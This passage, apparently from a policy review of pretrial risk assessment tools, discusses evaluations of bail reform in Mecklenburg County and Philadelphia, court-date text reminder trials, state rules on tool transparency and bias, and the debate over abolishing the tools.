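| Extra 100 are less reliable (30 percent miss) | 800 | 170 | 21.3 | 17.0 |

The original 700 people behave the same way in every row. When the extra 100 are more reliable than the original 700, attendance improves as a share of those released but worsens as a share of those arrested, so an official could truthfully report either an improvement or a decline.

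The share of arrested people who miss court is usually a safer measure of a reform than the share of released people who do. A new bail policy changes who is released, so people released before and after it may not be comparable, but it has much less influence on whom the police arrest. However, the share of arrested people who miss court combines the effect of having more people free to miss court with any change in how released people behave. To find out whether a condition such as money bail changes behavior, researchers need a case where the conditions changed but the number of people in jail did not.

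### What happened in Mecklenburg County

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, adopted the PSA in June 2014. It had used Virginia's tool since 2011, so its judges were already getting risk scores. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) examined 93,950 cases from 2012 to 2015 in which police took someone into custody. The researchers worked for the research organization MDRC, and Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA, also paid for the evaluation.

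The researchers had no comparison county, so they calculated an average for each month's arrests, fitted a trend to the months before June 2014 and extended it to predict what would have happened without the change. They focused on people arrested in December 2014, six months after the change. The figures are percentages of everyone arrested.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail | 51.1 | 40.4 |
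| Release on a promise or unsecured bond | 36.9 | 46.6 |
| Supervised release | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Booked into jail after arrest | 72.8 | 62.9 |
| In jail for at least two days | 50.8 | 44.7 |
| In jail for at least ten days | 17.7 | 15.9 |
| Missed at least one court date | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Missed two or more court dates | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Far fewer people had to pay for release, and the share who missed court was within a percentage point of the prediction. Redcross and colleagues concluded that the county had released more people without reducing attendance.

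That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on a small reduction in the county's use of jail. Most of the people who avoided jail would have been there for only a day or two. The average stay fell from a predicted 3.9 days to 3.2, in cases that lasted about 200 days, so defendants had hardly any more time to miss court. The results are weak evidence of what would happen if a county released people who now spend months in jail.

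The predictions were also uncertain, so the researchers did not report statistical significance. Cases took 12 days longer than predicted, which may have given defendants more hearings to miss, and felonies made up a growing share of arrests. The 0.7-point increase in missed court dates could be a small effect of the reform, a result of these other changes, or chance.

It is also doubtful that the PSA caused the drop in money bail. In Mecklenburg County, a magistrate makes the first release decision before staff have prepared a PSA report. At that stage, release on a promise or unsecured bond rose to 29.8 percent, compared with a predicted 18.0 percent. This 11.8-point increase was larger than the increase in final release decisions, so the magistrates' decisions could account for all of the final increase. The county had also trained its court staff and encouraged them to release more people,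 and Redcross and colleagues think such changes contributed greatly to the drop in money bail.

Domestic violence cases allow a test for an effect of the report itself, because state law lets only a judge decide release in those cases, and the judge sees the PSA. Judges set money bail in 51.2 percent of them, compared with a predicted 54.0 percent. The difference is small, but domestic violence cases are unusual, and a court that had never used a tool might respond more.

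### Risk level and race in Mecklenburg County

In a second report, Redcross and colleagues broke the results down by risk level. As the county wanted, money bail fell most for low-risk defendants, by 13 points, compared with six for moderate-risk and three for high-risk defendants. Attendance was close to the prediction at every level, although high-risk defendants missed court slightly more often than predicted (19.7 percent against 18.3).

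Moderate-risk and high-risk defendants missed court at nearly the same rate, which was 18.6 percent for the moderate-risk group. Jail may explain part of this, because the rates cover everyone arrested and high-risk defendants were more likely to be in jail, where they couldn't miss court.

The researchers also compared Black and white defendants. The table shows the percentage who missed court.

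| Risk level | Black, predicted | Black, actual | White, predicted | White, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.5 | 13.8 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Moderate | 17.8 | 18.7 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| High | 18.3 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 21.9 |

Among low-risk defendants, the predicted gap was 2.5 points and the actual gap was 6. Redcross and colleagues did not attribute the difference to the reform, because the monthly figures showed no clear break from the earlier trend. Their caution is reasonable because police arrested only about 230 low-risk white defendants a month, so two or three more absences would raise that group's rate by a point. With numbers this small, the study also can't rule out a wider gap.

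The report's main finding on race is that the reform had no effect on disparities. At each risk level, judges and magistrates set money bail about equally often for Black and white defendants before and after June 2014. Low-risk Black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as low-risk white defendants to be booked into jail, and that ratio did not change. The researchers attribute part of this gap to a higher share of domestic violence charges among the Black defendants, since those charges usually require a stay in jail until a judge can hear the case.

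A reform based on risk can widen the gap between groups in a way that comparing people at the same risk level doesn't show. Money bail fell most for low-risk people, who made up half of white defendants but only a third of Black defendants, so white defendants gained more. Weighting the published rates by the share of each group at each risk level suggests that the overall gap in money bail grew from about one percentage point to about two. The change is small, and both groups were much better off than predicted.

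The risk levels are approximate. The county did not have the PSA before June 2014, so the researchers reconstructed scores from state records. The reconstructed risk levels matched the actual ones in about 70 percent of the cases they could check.

### Does money bail bring people to court?

Philadelphia comes close to the ideal test, because its bail orders changed while the number of people in jail did not. On 21 February 2018 the new district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that prosecutors would stop asking for money bail for 25 types of offense, which made up nearly two-thirds of the city's cases and included some felonies. Magistrates could still set any bail they chose.

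In *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, Ouss and Stevenson (2022) compared defendants charged with these offenses to those charged with other offenses, before and after the announcement. Release without monetary conditions or supervision became 11 percentage points more common. Pretrial detention did not change, because most of those who benefited would have been released anyway, by paying a deposit of $500 or less or by agreeing to supervision or an unsecured bond.

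Roughly the same people were therefore released, but fewer of them stood to lose money if they missed court. If money bail deters absences, more people should have missed court, but Ouss and Stevenson found no sign of this. Their estimates were close to zero and precise enough to rule out even small increases. They found the same when they looked at subgroups to separate the effect of money from that of supervision, and when they looked only at felonies. The version they published in a journal in 2023 reaches the same conclusion.

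This is surprising because defendants stood to lose money by missing court. A defendant with bail set at $5,000 paid a $500 deposit and got $350 back after attending every hearing. A defendant who missed one lost the deposit and owed the other $4,500. Ouss and Stevenson suggest that many people attend simply because a court told them to. Others may already fear the arrest warrant that follows an absence, so the money adds little incentive. People who forget, or whose lives are in disorder, may not be choosing to miss court, so a financial penalty may not change their behavior.

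Ouss and Stevenson cite two older studies with contrary findings. A 1981 study by Myers found that higher bonds were associated with fewer missed court dates in New York in 1971. In 2004, Helland and Tabarrok found that felony defendants released through a bondsman missed court less often than similar defendants released on recognizance. Both studies relied on statistical adjustments to make the defendants comparable, which gives weaker evidence than a policy that changed bail for a whole class of cases at once.

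But the results may also differ because the bail was different. A bondsman has a financial reason to get a client to court, but Philadelphia's deposit system left bondsmen with little business. The Philadelphia result applies to low bail for less serious charges, so it doesn't show that a $50,000 bond has no effect on whether someone facing a long sentence comes to court.

More people in Kentucky missed court when automatic release replaced money bail, but some of them would otherwise have been in jail. When this is taken into account, Kentucky's experience is consistent with Philadelphia's.

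In Pittsburgh, having a public defender at the bail hearing had much the same effect on bail as Philadelphia's new policy. Judges there already received scores from a local risk tool that never recommended money bail, yet they set it about half the time. For *The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings*, Anwar, Bushway and Engberg (2022) arranged for public defenders to cover some night and weekend shifts but not others, on an alternating schedule. The two groups had 2,002 and 2,089 cases.

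Sixty percent of defendants with a public defender were released without money bail, compared with 49 percent of those without one. Judges were also more likely to follow the tool's recommendation or be more lenient than it advised. Detention immediately after the hearing fell by five percentage points, but the difference had disappeared two weeks later. Defendants with a public defender were no more likely to miss their preliminary hearing, although more of them were rearrested for theft. The study did not track attendance at later hearings, so it is weaker evidence on missed court dates than the Philadelphia study. It does show that a tool's recommendation can have more influence when a lawyer argues for it.

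### Clearer summonses and text messages

Courts can also try to improve attendance directly rather than through bail decisions. The largest tests took place in New York City, where police issue summonses for offenses such as disorderly conduct and carrying an open container of alcohol. People who get a summons usually aren't arrested and never have a bail hearing. They have to come to court 60 to 90 days later, and about 40 percent used to miss that date.

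The old summons form gave the court date near the bottom, below the officer's details, and had the warning about a warrant for missing court only on the back. The city moved the date and place to the top and put the warning on the front in bold. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah compared people who got one of an officer's last old forms with people who got one of the same officer's first new ones in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*. The new form reduced missed court dates by 6.2 percentage points, from 47 percent.

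An online experiment suggests why. The researchers asked 725 New Yorkers to imagine getting a summons and showed them one of the two forms. A few minutes later, 38 percent of those who saw the new form could recall the court date, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the old one.

The researchers then randomly assigned 23,243 people with the new form to get either no text messages or texts seven days, three days and one day before court. Of those who got no texts, 37.9 percent missed court, compared with 29.9 percent of those who did. Messages that mentioned the warrant reduced absences by 8.9 percentage points, messages that only helped people plan the trip reduced them by 6, and a combination of the two reduced them by 9.9.

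However, only about 11 percent of people had given the police a phone number, so an eight-point reduction among them lowers the citywide rate by less than one point. The redesigned form did more for attendance overall because everybody got it. People in neighborhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents were less likely to have given a number, either because officers didn't ask or because people didn't trust the police with it.

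Cases that start with an arrest are more serious. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, who were accused of felonies, misdemeanors or supervision violations. Half got text reminders in English, Spanish or Vietnamese, on the same schedule as in New York.

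| | Without texts | With texts | Reduction in points (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant for missing the first court date | 12.1 | 9.7 | 2.5 (0.9 to 4.1) |
| Warrant for missing any court date | 20.7 | 17.6 | 3.1 (1.1 to 5.1) |
| Jailed for missing court | 6.6 | 5.2 | 1.4 (0.2 to 2.6) |

The trial counted warrants, which don't capture every absence because a judge can excuse someone who was ill. The benefit was similar for felony and misdemeanor cases. The texts cost about 60 cents per defendant per case, so the county spent roughly $20 for each client who avoided a warrant and $43 for each who avoided jail. These figures exclude the cost of setting up the system.

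### Trials in which texts made no clear difference

Other trials listed by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had mixed results. Emanuel and Ho found a large reduction in missed first hearings in an unnamed court system in 2018 and 2019, but no statistically significant effect on jail bookings. Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018) and Owens and Sloan (2023) found reductions that could have been due to chance. In a 2017 trial by Chivers and Barnes, people who got texts were slightly more likely to end up with a warrant than those who did not, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

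| Trial | People | Percent who missed court or got a warrant without texts | Change with texts, in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21 | −8.2 | Yes |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 23,243 | 37.9 | −8 | Yes |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | 12.1 | −2.5 | Yes |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13 | −2 | No |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50 | −6 | No |
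| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5 | +1.8 | No |

These results conflict less than they appear to in the last column. The Chivers and Barnes trial had so few participants that its estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so texts could have reduced warrants by as much as they did in Santa Clara. Both eight-point reductions come from courts hearing minor cases. A county whose courts hear more serious cases, or where most people already come to court, can probably expect a reduction of two or three points.

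That is still several times the 0.65 points in the Dane County calculation. A text message goes directly to the defendant, while a score can affect attendance only if it changes the judge's decision.

### Transport and other obstacles

Reminders can't help someone who knows the date but has no way to get to court. *Failure to Appear in Court* (Currin, 2026) reviews research on why people miss hearings. It was written for Dane County, which still uses the PSA. In studies from Jefferson County, Kentucky, and Salt Lake County, Utah, the main reasons included lack of transport, not knowing the date and not understanding the process. A study of 3,699 San Francisco cases found that people with unstable housing were more likely to miss court. In Harris County, Texas, some people stayed away because they feared or distrusted the courts.

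Studies like these help a county decide what to offer, but they don't measure how much free rides would raise attendance. Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants miss court and five of those 20 had no transport. Free rides could raise attendance by at most five percentage points, and by less if some of the five don't take the ride or have another reason to miss court, such as a shift at work. A county could measure the effect by offering rides to a random half of defendants, as Santa Clara did with texts.

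Currin recommends that Dane County start with reminders. Defendants there get texts only if they sign up, and she would enroll everyone unless they opt out. In October 2025, defendants had attended every required hearing in 64 percent of the county's open cases. That figure has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the PSA has helped or harmed attendance.

Better attendance by defendants would also solve only part of the courts' attendance problem, because other people miss court too, and no pretrial tool scores them. Currin cites a study of ten years of Philadelphia records in which a defendant missed court in 19 percent of cases, while a witness, victim, police officer, lawyer or other necessary person did so in 53 percent.

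### Using the score to decide who gets help

A failure to appear (FTA) score could be more useful for deciding who gets help attending court than for setting bail, partly because offering help to a defendant wrongly labeled high-risk would do them little harm. Whether the score is worth using this way depends on how much the help costs.

A framework that recommends text reminders only for defendants above a certain risk score saves almost nothing. In Kentucky's 2013 figures, 6 percent of released defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score missed court. If texts prevent a fifth of absences, roughly as they did in Santa Clara, a court would have to text 83 of these defendants to prevent one absence, at a total cost of $50. Currin cites an estimate, from a guide to reminder programs, that a missed date costs the government $1,496. Texting the lowest-risk defendants would still pay for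 itself if the true cost were a tenth of that.

More expensive help is different. Suppose a county can provide rides for $40 per defendant, and rides also prevent a fifth of absences.

| FTA score | Missed court in Kentucky (percent) | Cost of rides per absence prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $3,333 |
| 3 | 11 | $1,818 |
| 4 | 17 | $1,176 |
| 6 | 30 | $667 |

If a missed court date costs $1,496, the rides are worth paying for when defendants score four or more. The county could use the score to spend its money on the groups that miss court most often.

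The weak point of this argument is its assumption that rides would prevent the same share of absences at every score. The score predicts who will miss court but does not measure whether a ride would help them. A larger share of people with high scores may be avoiding court on purpose, and a free ride would not change their minds. The New York texts did reduce absences more in the poorest fifth of neighborhoods, by 12.5 points compared with 6.4 elsewhere, but that result compares neighborhoods rather than scores.

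The New York and Santa Clara trials assigned texts at random without using a risk score, so they can't show whether help improves attendance more at some scores than at others. To test this, a county could offer rides to a random half of the defendants at each score and compare the improvement in attendance. It should first check how well the score predicts missed court among its own defendants. In Dane County, missed-court rates rose only modestly with the FTA score, so choosing people by score would be little better than choosing them at random. In Pennington County, the Native American defendants with the lowest scores had the highest recorded rate of missed court, so a program for high scorers would have excluded them.

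Scores also become outdated once a court starts helping people attend. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that developers built many tools from the records of people who got no reminders, so the tools may overestimate risk for people who get them. If texts prevent a fifth of absences, a score that used to mean a 30 percent chance of missing court now means 24 percent. A judge who relies on the old figure could set bail based on a risk that the texts have already lowered.

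Replies to the texts may offer a cheaper way to find people who need more help. In Santa Clara, the texts asked clients to confirm that they were coming, and 51 percent did. Of those who did not confirm, 16.8 percent got a warrant at their first court date, nearly six times the 2.9 percent rate among those who did. By comparison, Kentucky defendants with the highest FTA score were five times as likely to miss court as those with the lowest. Confirming may itself have encouraged some people to attend, and some of those who never replied had a wrong number on file. But a court could still telephone people who haven't replied, or ask their lawyers to find them, without knowing why they haven't.

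## How the tools are regulated, and the case for dropping them

Most state rules on pretrial risk assessment require counties to test a tool's accuracy, publish how it assigns points or look for racial differences, but they rarely require anyone to check whether judges make better decisions with it. Since 2018, many civil rights groups have argued that courts should drop the tools.

### California's rules on testing and disclosure

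The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 36* (2019) sets some of the most detailed rules. Any local agency that uses a pretrial tool must validate it at least once every three years by measuring how well it predicts missed court dates and new offenses, and whether it has a disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity. The agency must also publish every item, its weight and how staff score it, and must make sure it can do so before choosing a tool. That seems to exclude COMPAS, because its formula is a trade secret.

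An agency should test the tool on its own latest data, but if it has none, it may use data from a similar California county. This exception weakens the rule because the same scale can perform very differently in two places, as the PSA's scale for missed court dates did in Pennington and Bernalillo counties.

The law also has weak requirements for detecting bias by income, although the legislature said it wanted to find such bias. The law's definition of validation leaves income out, and the state has to report on income only "if feasible".

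Counties can easily obey the disclosure rule because, as Desmarais and colleagues note, the developers of most widely used tools already publish their items and scoring. The reporting rule has worked much less well. It requires the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, to publish risk levels and predictive accuracy by race each year, along with how often judges depart from recommendations. The council's *SB 36* (2024) covers only the 17 courts in an earlier pilot program, because no others had the systems to supply the data. Four of those had stopped sending case records by the start of 2023. Los Angeles, by far the largest, stopped that January while it upgraded its computers.

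The law also calls for figures by ZIP code, which researchers could have used as a rough guide to income. About 66 percent of cases had no ZIP code, so the Council did not publish these figures.

The Council interprets the reporting rule as applying only where a county has enough funding and its court can supply case-level data. But the law also names agencies that the state pays to perform risk assessments, and the state has funded pretrial programs in every county since 2021, so on a plain reading all 58 counties should now be reporting.

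The legislature also asked for recommendations by July 2022 on how to reduce bias. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) came out six months late. It made four general recommendations and left each pilot county to develop its own strategy.

### The right to see and contest a score

Idaho was the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial tools, according to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The law opens the records behind a tool to public inspection and bars developers from citing trade secrets to withhold them. Defendants may review all the data and calculations that produced their own scores.

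The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), as introduced, would have required every tool to be "free of bias", meaning that formal tests had shown it to predict equally well for people in protected classes and for everyone else. Opponents asked whether this would hold back bail reform. Greg Chaney, the legislator behind the bill, told MuckRock in *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* that he would rather eliminate the tools than use a biased system. The final law kept the disclosure rules but dropped the bias test.

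The test would have been hard to apply anyway, because "successfully" could mean equal AUCs, equal calibration or equal error rates. The COMPAS dispute showed that a tool can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

Illinois also gives defense lawyers information about the scoring system and lets them challenge a tool's validity in court, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *Key Accomplishments of the Pretrial Fairness Act* (2023). These rights do little for defendants who lack a lawyer with time to use them, and in many counties no defense lawyer attends the first hearing.

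Even with a lawyer, a defendant can correct a factual error much more easily than challenge the scoring formula. A lawyer who proves that prosecutors had already dismissed a pending case can lower a client's PSA scores. To prove that the scale overstates risk for people of the client's race in that county, the lawyer would need thousands of case records and a statistician.

### Limits on jailing someone because of a score

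Illinois law also bars judges from detaining a defendant solely because of a score. Judges can easily comply, because they can nearly always give another reason, such as the charge. The rule doesn't protect a defendant whom a judge jails despite a low score.

That seems to happen often in Chicago. The Coalition to End Money Bond (2026) sent observers to detention hearings at the city's Leighton Criminal Courthouse. About 30 percent of the defendants had low scores that pointed to release with limited conditions, but judges jailed or electronically monitored 80 percent of them. The coalition campaigned for the Illinois law and wants fewer people in jail. Its observers saw only cases in which prosecutors had asked for detention, so many of the charges were probably serious, and a judge may have good reason to detain someone with a low score. Still, judges seem to have given the scores little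 weight in these hearings.

Rules about whom a court may detain at all set a stronger limit, as a California case shows. In January 2021 Gerald Kowalczyk tried to buy a hamburger with six credit cards, at least three of which other people had lost. He had 64 prior convictions, mostly for misdemeanors, and scored in the highest-risk category, according to The Marshall Project (2026). A judge set bail at $75,000, then denied bail when Kowalczyk asked for a lower amount. He spent six months in jail before pleading no contest to a misdemeanor.

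The California Supreme Court's decision in *In re Kowalczyk*, written by Chief Justice Guerrero (2026), settled when judges may deny bail. Outside capital cases, they may do so only for felonies involving violence, sexual assault or threats of great bodily harm, and only with clear and convincing evidence of a "substantial likelihood" that the defendant would seriously hurt someone if released. In all other cases, any money bail must generally be an amount the defendant can reasonably attain.

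Under this ruling, no risk score could have justified denying Kowalczyk bail, because his charges did not fall within the exceptions to the right to bail. A high score for missing court cannot justify denying bail in any noncapital case, because the exceptions for those cases concern only physical harm. Even a PSA violence flag would be weak evidence of a substantial likelihood of such harm, since most people who are flagged are not arrested for a new violent offense.

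Scores can still influence release conditions and the amount of bail, and judges may disagree about what a defendant can reasonably attain. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research welcomed the ruling in *California Court Upholds Constitutional Pretrial Decisions* (2026). The group promotes the PSA, so its support shows that it is possible to back a tool and still want the law, not a score, to decide who is eligible for detention.

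### SB 10 and the 2020 referendum

California had earlier come close to making risk scores central to its bail system. *Exploring Alternatives to Cash Bail* (Barno, Martínez and Williams, 2019) reports that the state's median bail was $50,000, more than five times the median in the other states. Senate Bill 10, which the governor signed on 28 August 2018, would have abolished cash bail. Jails would have released most people accused of misdemeanors within 12 hours. Staff would have given risk scores to people accused of felonies. Courts could have released them under supervision, or detained them if no conditions would reasonably assure public safety or court attendance.

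The bill left a lot to local choice. The text filed with the California Attorney General defined "high risk" as a "significant level" of risk without giving a percentage, so two counties could have used the same tool and set different cutoffs.

Orange County had been trying a similar approach since February 2016, using Virginia's tool to help choose felony defendants for supervised release without cash bail. Barno and colleagues found no significant increase in releases. Supervised defendants missed court less often than similar defendants who had paid cash bail. However, judges chose who got supervision, so unrecorded differences between the groups may explain part of this result.

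SB 10 never took effect. The bail bond industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected the law. Bail companies opposed it because it would have put them out of business, and some civil rights groups because of its risk scores and detention powers. The vote therefore doesn't clearly show what voters thought of risk assessment.

The vote preserved cash bail, but the tools kept spreading. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), all 58 of the state's trial courts now use one, and pretrial programs produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025. Thirty-seven counties use the PSA or are moving to it. They chose it because it needs no interview and reduces staff workload, reasons that have little to do with accuracy or fairness.

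### The turn against the tools

In July 2018, shortly before SB 10 passed, civil rights groups published a joint statement urging courts to end money bail and release most defendants without using risk scores. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* lists 119 signatories, including the ACLU and the NAACP. They also set conditions for places that kept a tool:

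- It must never recommend detention.
- It must express its estimate as the chance of success, not failure.
- Defense lawyers must be able to inspect and challenge the inputs.
- Independent experts must retest it at least once a year, and ideally every quarter.
- The county must stop using it if an independent audit does not show that it reduced detention.

Quarterly testing is unrealistic for most counties because they have too few cases. Pennington County's study averaged about 320 cases a quarter, and only about 100 of those had white defendants. Dividing these defendants evenly among the PSA's six scores would leave about 17 at each score.

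The last condition is much more useful, because it tests what the tool does to people instead of how well it predicts. It would also be hard to meet. Dane County would have had to stop using the PSA, since the county's trial found no significant change in days spent in jail.

The Pretrial Justice Institute supported risk assessment as a way to reduce detention until 2020, when it called for courts to abolish all pretrial tools. In a statement that Desmarais and colleagues quote, it described the predictions as "really very weak guesses about the future". This is somewhat too harsh, because although the tools' accuracy is modest, the rate of missed court dates usually rises with the score.

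### The argument for abolition

Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, make a fuller case for dropping the tools, starting with the data. New York City was redesigning its tool using records from 2009 to 2015, when police made some stops that courts later held unconstitutional. Officers in those years might have arrested a young Black man where they would have left a white man alone, so an arrest doesn't mean the same thing for both.

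Like Gouldin, they argue that the tools predict the wrong events. A judge needs to know whether someone will flee, threaten a witness or commit a violent crime, all of which are rare, but most tools predict any missed hearing or new arrest.

Robinson and Koepke's third argument is about who sets the threshold for "high risk". Setting it is a moral choice, but officials often make that choice out of public view, and the label can hide it. About 74 percent of people in the PSA's highest-risk group are not arrested again before their case ends. They cite a survey in which at least two-thirds of Americans, when given such numbers, supported releasing people whom tools often rate moderate or high risk.

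Finally, they worry that a new tool uses up money and political energy that could go to larger changes. They would release most defendants automatically under simple rules and hold a careful hearing on conditions for most of the rest. Prosecutors could seek detention only for a small group of defendants, after a hearing with stronger protections. This argument requires only that the tools do less good than the alternatives, not that they do harm.

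### The reply, and the burden of proof

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin wrote their defense in response to the Pretrial Justice Institute, and 19 other researchers endorsed the open letter it was based on. Some of those 19 had helped build pretrial tools, including Lowenkamp, Terranova and Ward. But Sandra Mayson, who sees prediction itself as the problem, also endorsed the letter.

Supporters of the tools argue that judges will assess risk with or without them, because bail laws require it. Without a tool, a judge with a few minutes to read a file weighs the facts in a way nobody else can inspect. A tool's weights are visible, and developers can correct them more easily than anyone can correct a judge's bias. Studies of the tools have also shown that typically no more than 1 to 3 percent of released defendants are arrested for violence, and defense lawyers can cite that figure to argue for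 release.

They say the evidence that the tools worsen racial disparities "simply is not there". ProPublica's study does not provide that evidence, because it compared scores with later arrests and did not compare decisions made with and without a tool.

They are right about the research, but a lack of evidence that the tools widen racial gaps does not show that they don't. Robinson and Koepke had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They knew of no tool that researchers had shown not to worsen disparities, so they thought any county adopting one was taking a risk with its Black defendants. The later review by Lawson and colleagues did not settle the question.

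The burden of proof can reasonably depend on whether a county already uses a tool. A county without one would have to pay for it and train staff, so supporters should show what the county would gain. A county that already has one could remove it from a random half of hearings, as Dane County did, and see what changes.

Desmarais and colleagues support the Pretrial Justice Institute's call to make few people eligible for detention and to give those people proper hearings. They also want a presumption of release and a right to contest every score. They and the Institute still disagree mainly about whether a judge should see a score at all.

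### Which comparison is fair

Both sides tend to choose a comparison that helps their case. Robinson and Koepke compare the tools with a system that has automatic release, thorough hearings and very little detention. That comparison makes sense for a legislature rewriting its bail laws. It is less useful to a county where judges decide within minutes, often without a defense lawyer present, because abolishing the tool there would not create those safeguards.

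Desmarais and colleagues compare a tool's predictions with judges' unaided judgment, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study supports them on accuracy. But courts give judges a score and let them decide, so the useful comparison is between judges who see a score and judges who don't. The Dane County trial made that comparison, and outcomes did not significantly improve when the commissioner saw the scores.

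Kentucky's automatic release program is the kind of rule that abolitionists favor, and it changed release decisions far more than the state's earlier recommendations to judges did. But staff used a risk score to decide who qualified. A rule based only on the charge would not need a tool, although it would treat someone who had missed ten hearings the same as someone who had missed none.

### Changes since 2020

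Few places appear to have abandoned risk assessment entirely. Most of the counties and cities on the PSA's current list started using it after the Pretrial Justice Institute had changed its position. Places have more often responded to criticism by changing the tool or limiting its use, as the Colorado district that includes Mesa County did when it withdrew its bond guidelines.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, changed its tool after a 2020 study found that its scale for predicting missed court dates was miscalibrated by race and sex. Minnesota's tool predicted less well for Black and Native American defendants, and in 2023 a committee chose a replacement that showed no racial or gender bias in testing. NAPSA, which describes both cases, supports using tools to identify people who need help but says courts should never use them to detain anyone. In January 2024, NAPSA could also say that no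 published validation study had recommended dropping a tool because of bias. That defense is weaker now because the 2025 Pennington County study recommended against using the missed-court score to set release conditions.

Illinois ended money bail on 18 September 2023, after its Supreme Court upheld the law 5–2, Capitol News Illinois reported. The state still allows risk assessment. Its Supreme Court may adopt a statewide tool and must consider adopting one that does not discriminate by race, gender, education, socioeconomic status or neighborhood, according to Counsel Stack's *725 Ill. Comp. Stat. 110-6.4*.

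The law oddly defines a tool by its effects. FindLaw's *Statewide risk-assessment tool* gives the definition as a screening instrument that "demonstrates reduced instances" of missed court dates or "prevents future criminal activity". A prediction alone does neither, and the PSA did neither in Dane County. If courts took the definition literally, few existing tools would qualify. But it does at least require a tool to improve results, which California's validation rules do not.

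Federal policy has since turned against states that end money bail. On 25 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to list places that had substantially eliminated cash bail for crimes posing a clear threat to public safety. The order also directed federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from those places. It targets cashless bail rather than risk scores, so a county could bring back money bail and keep its tool. Judges might then use the scores to set bail amounts.
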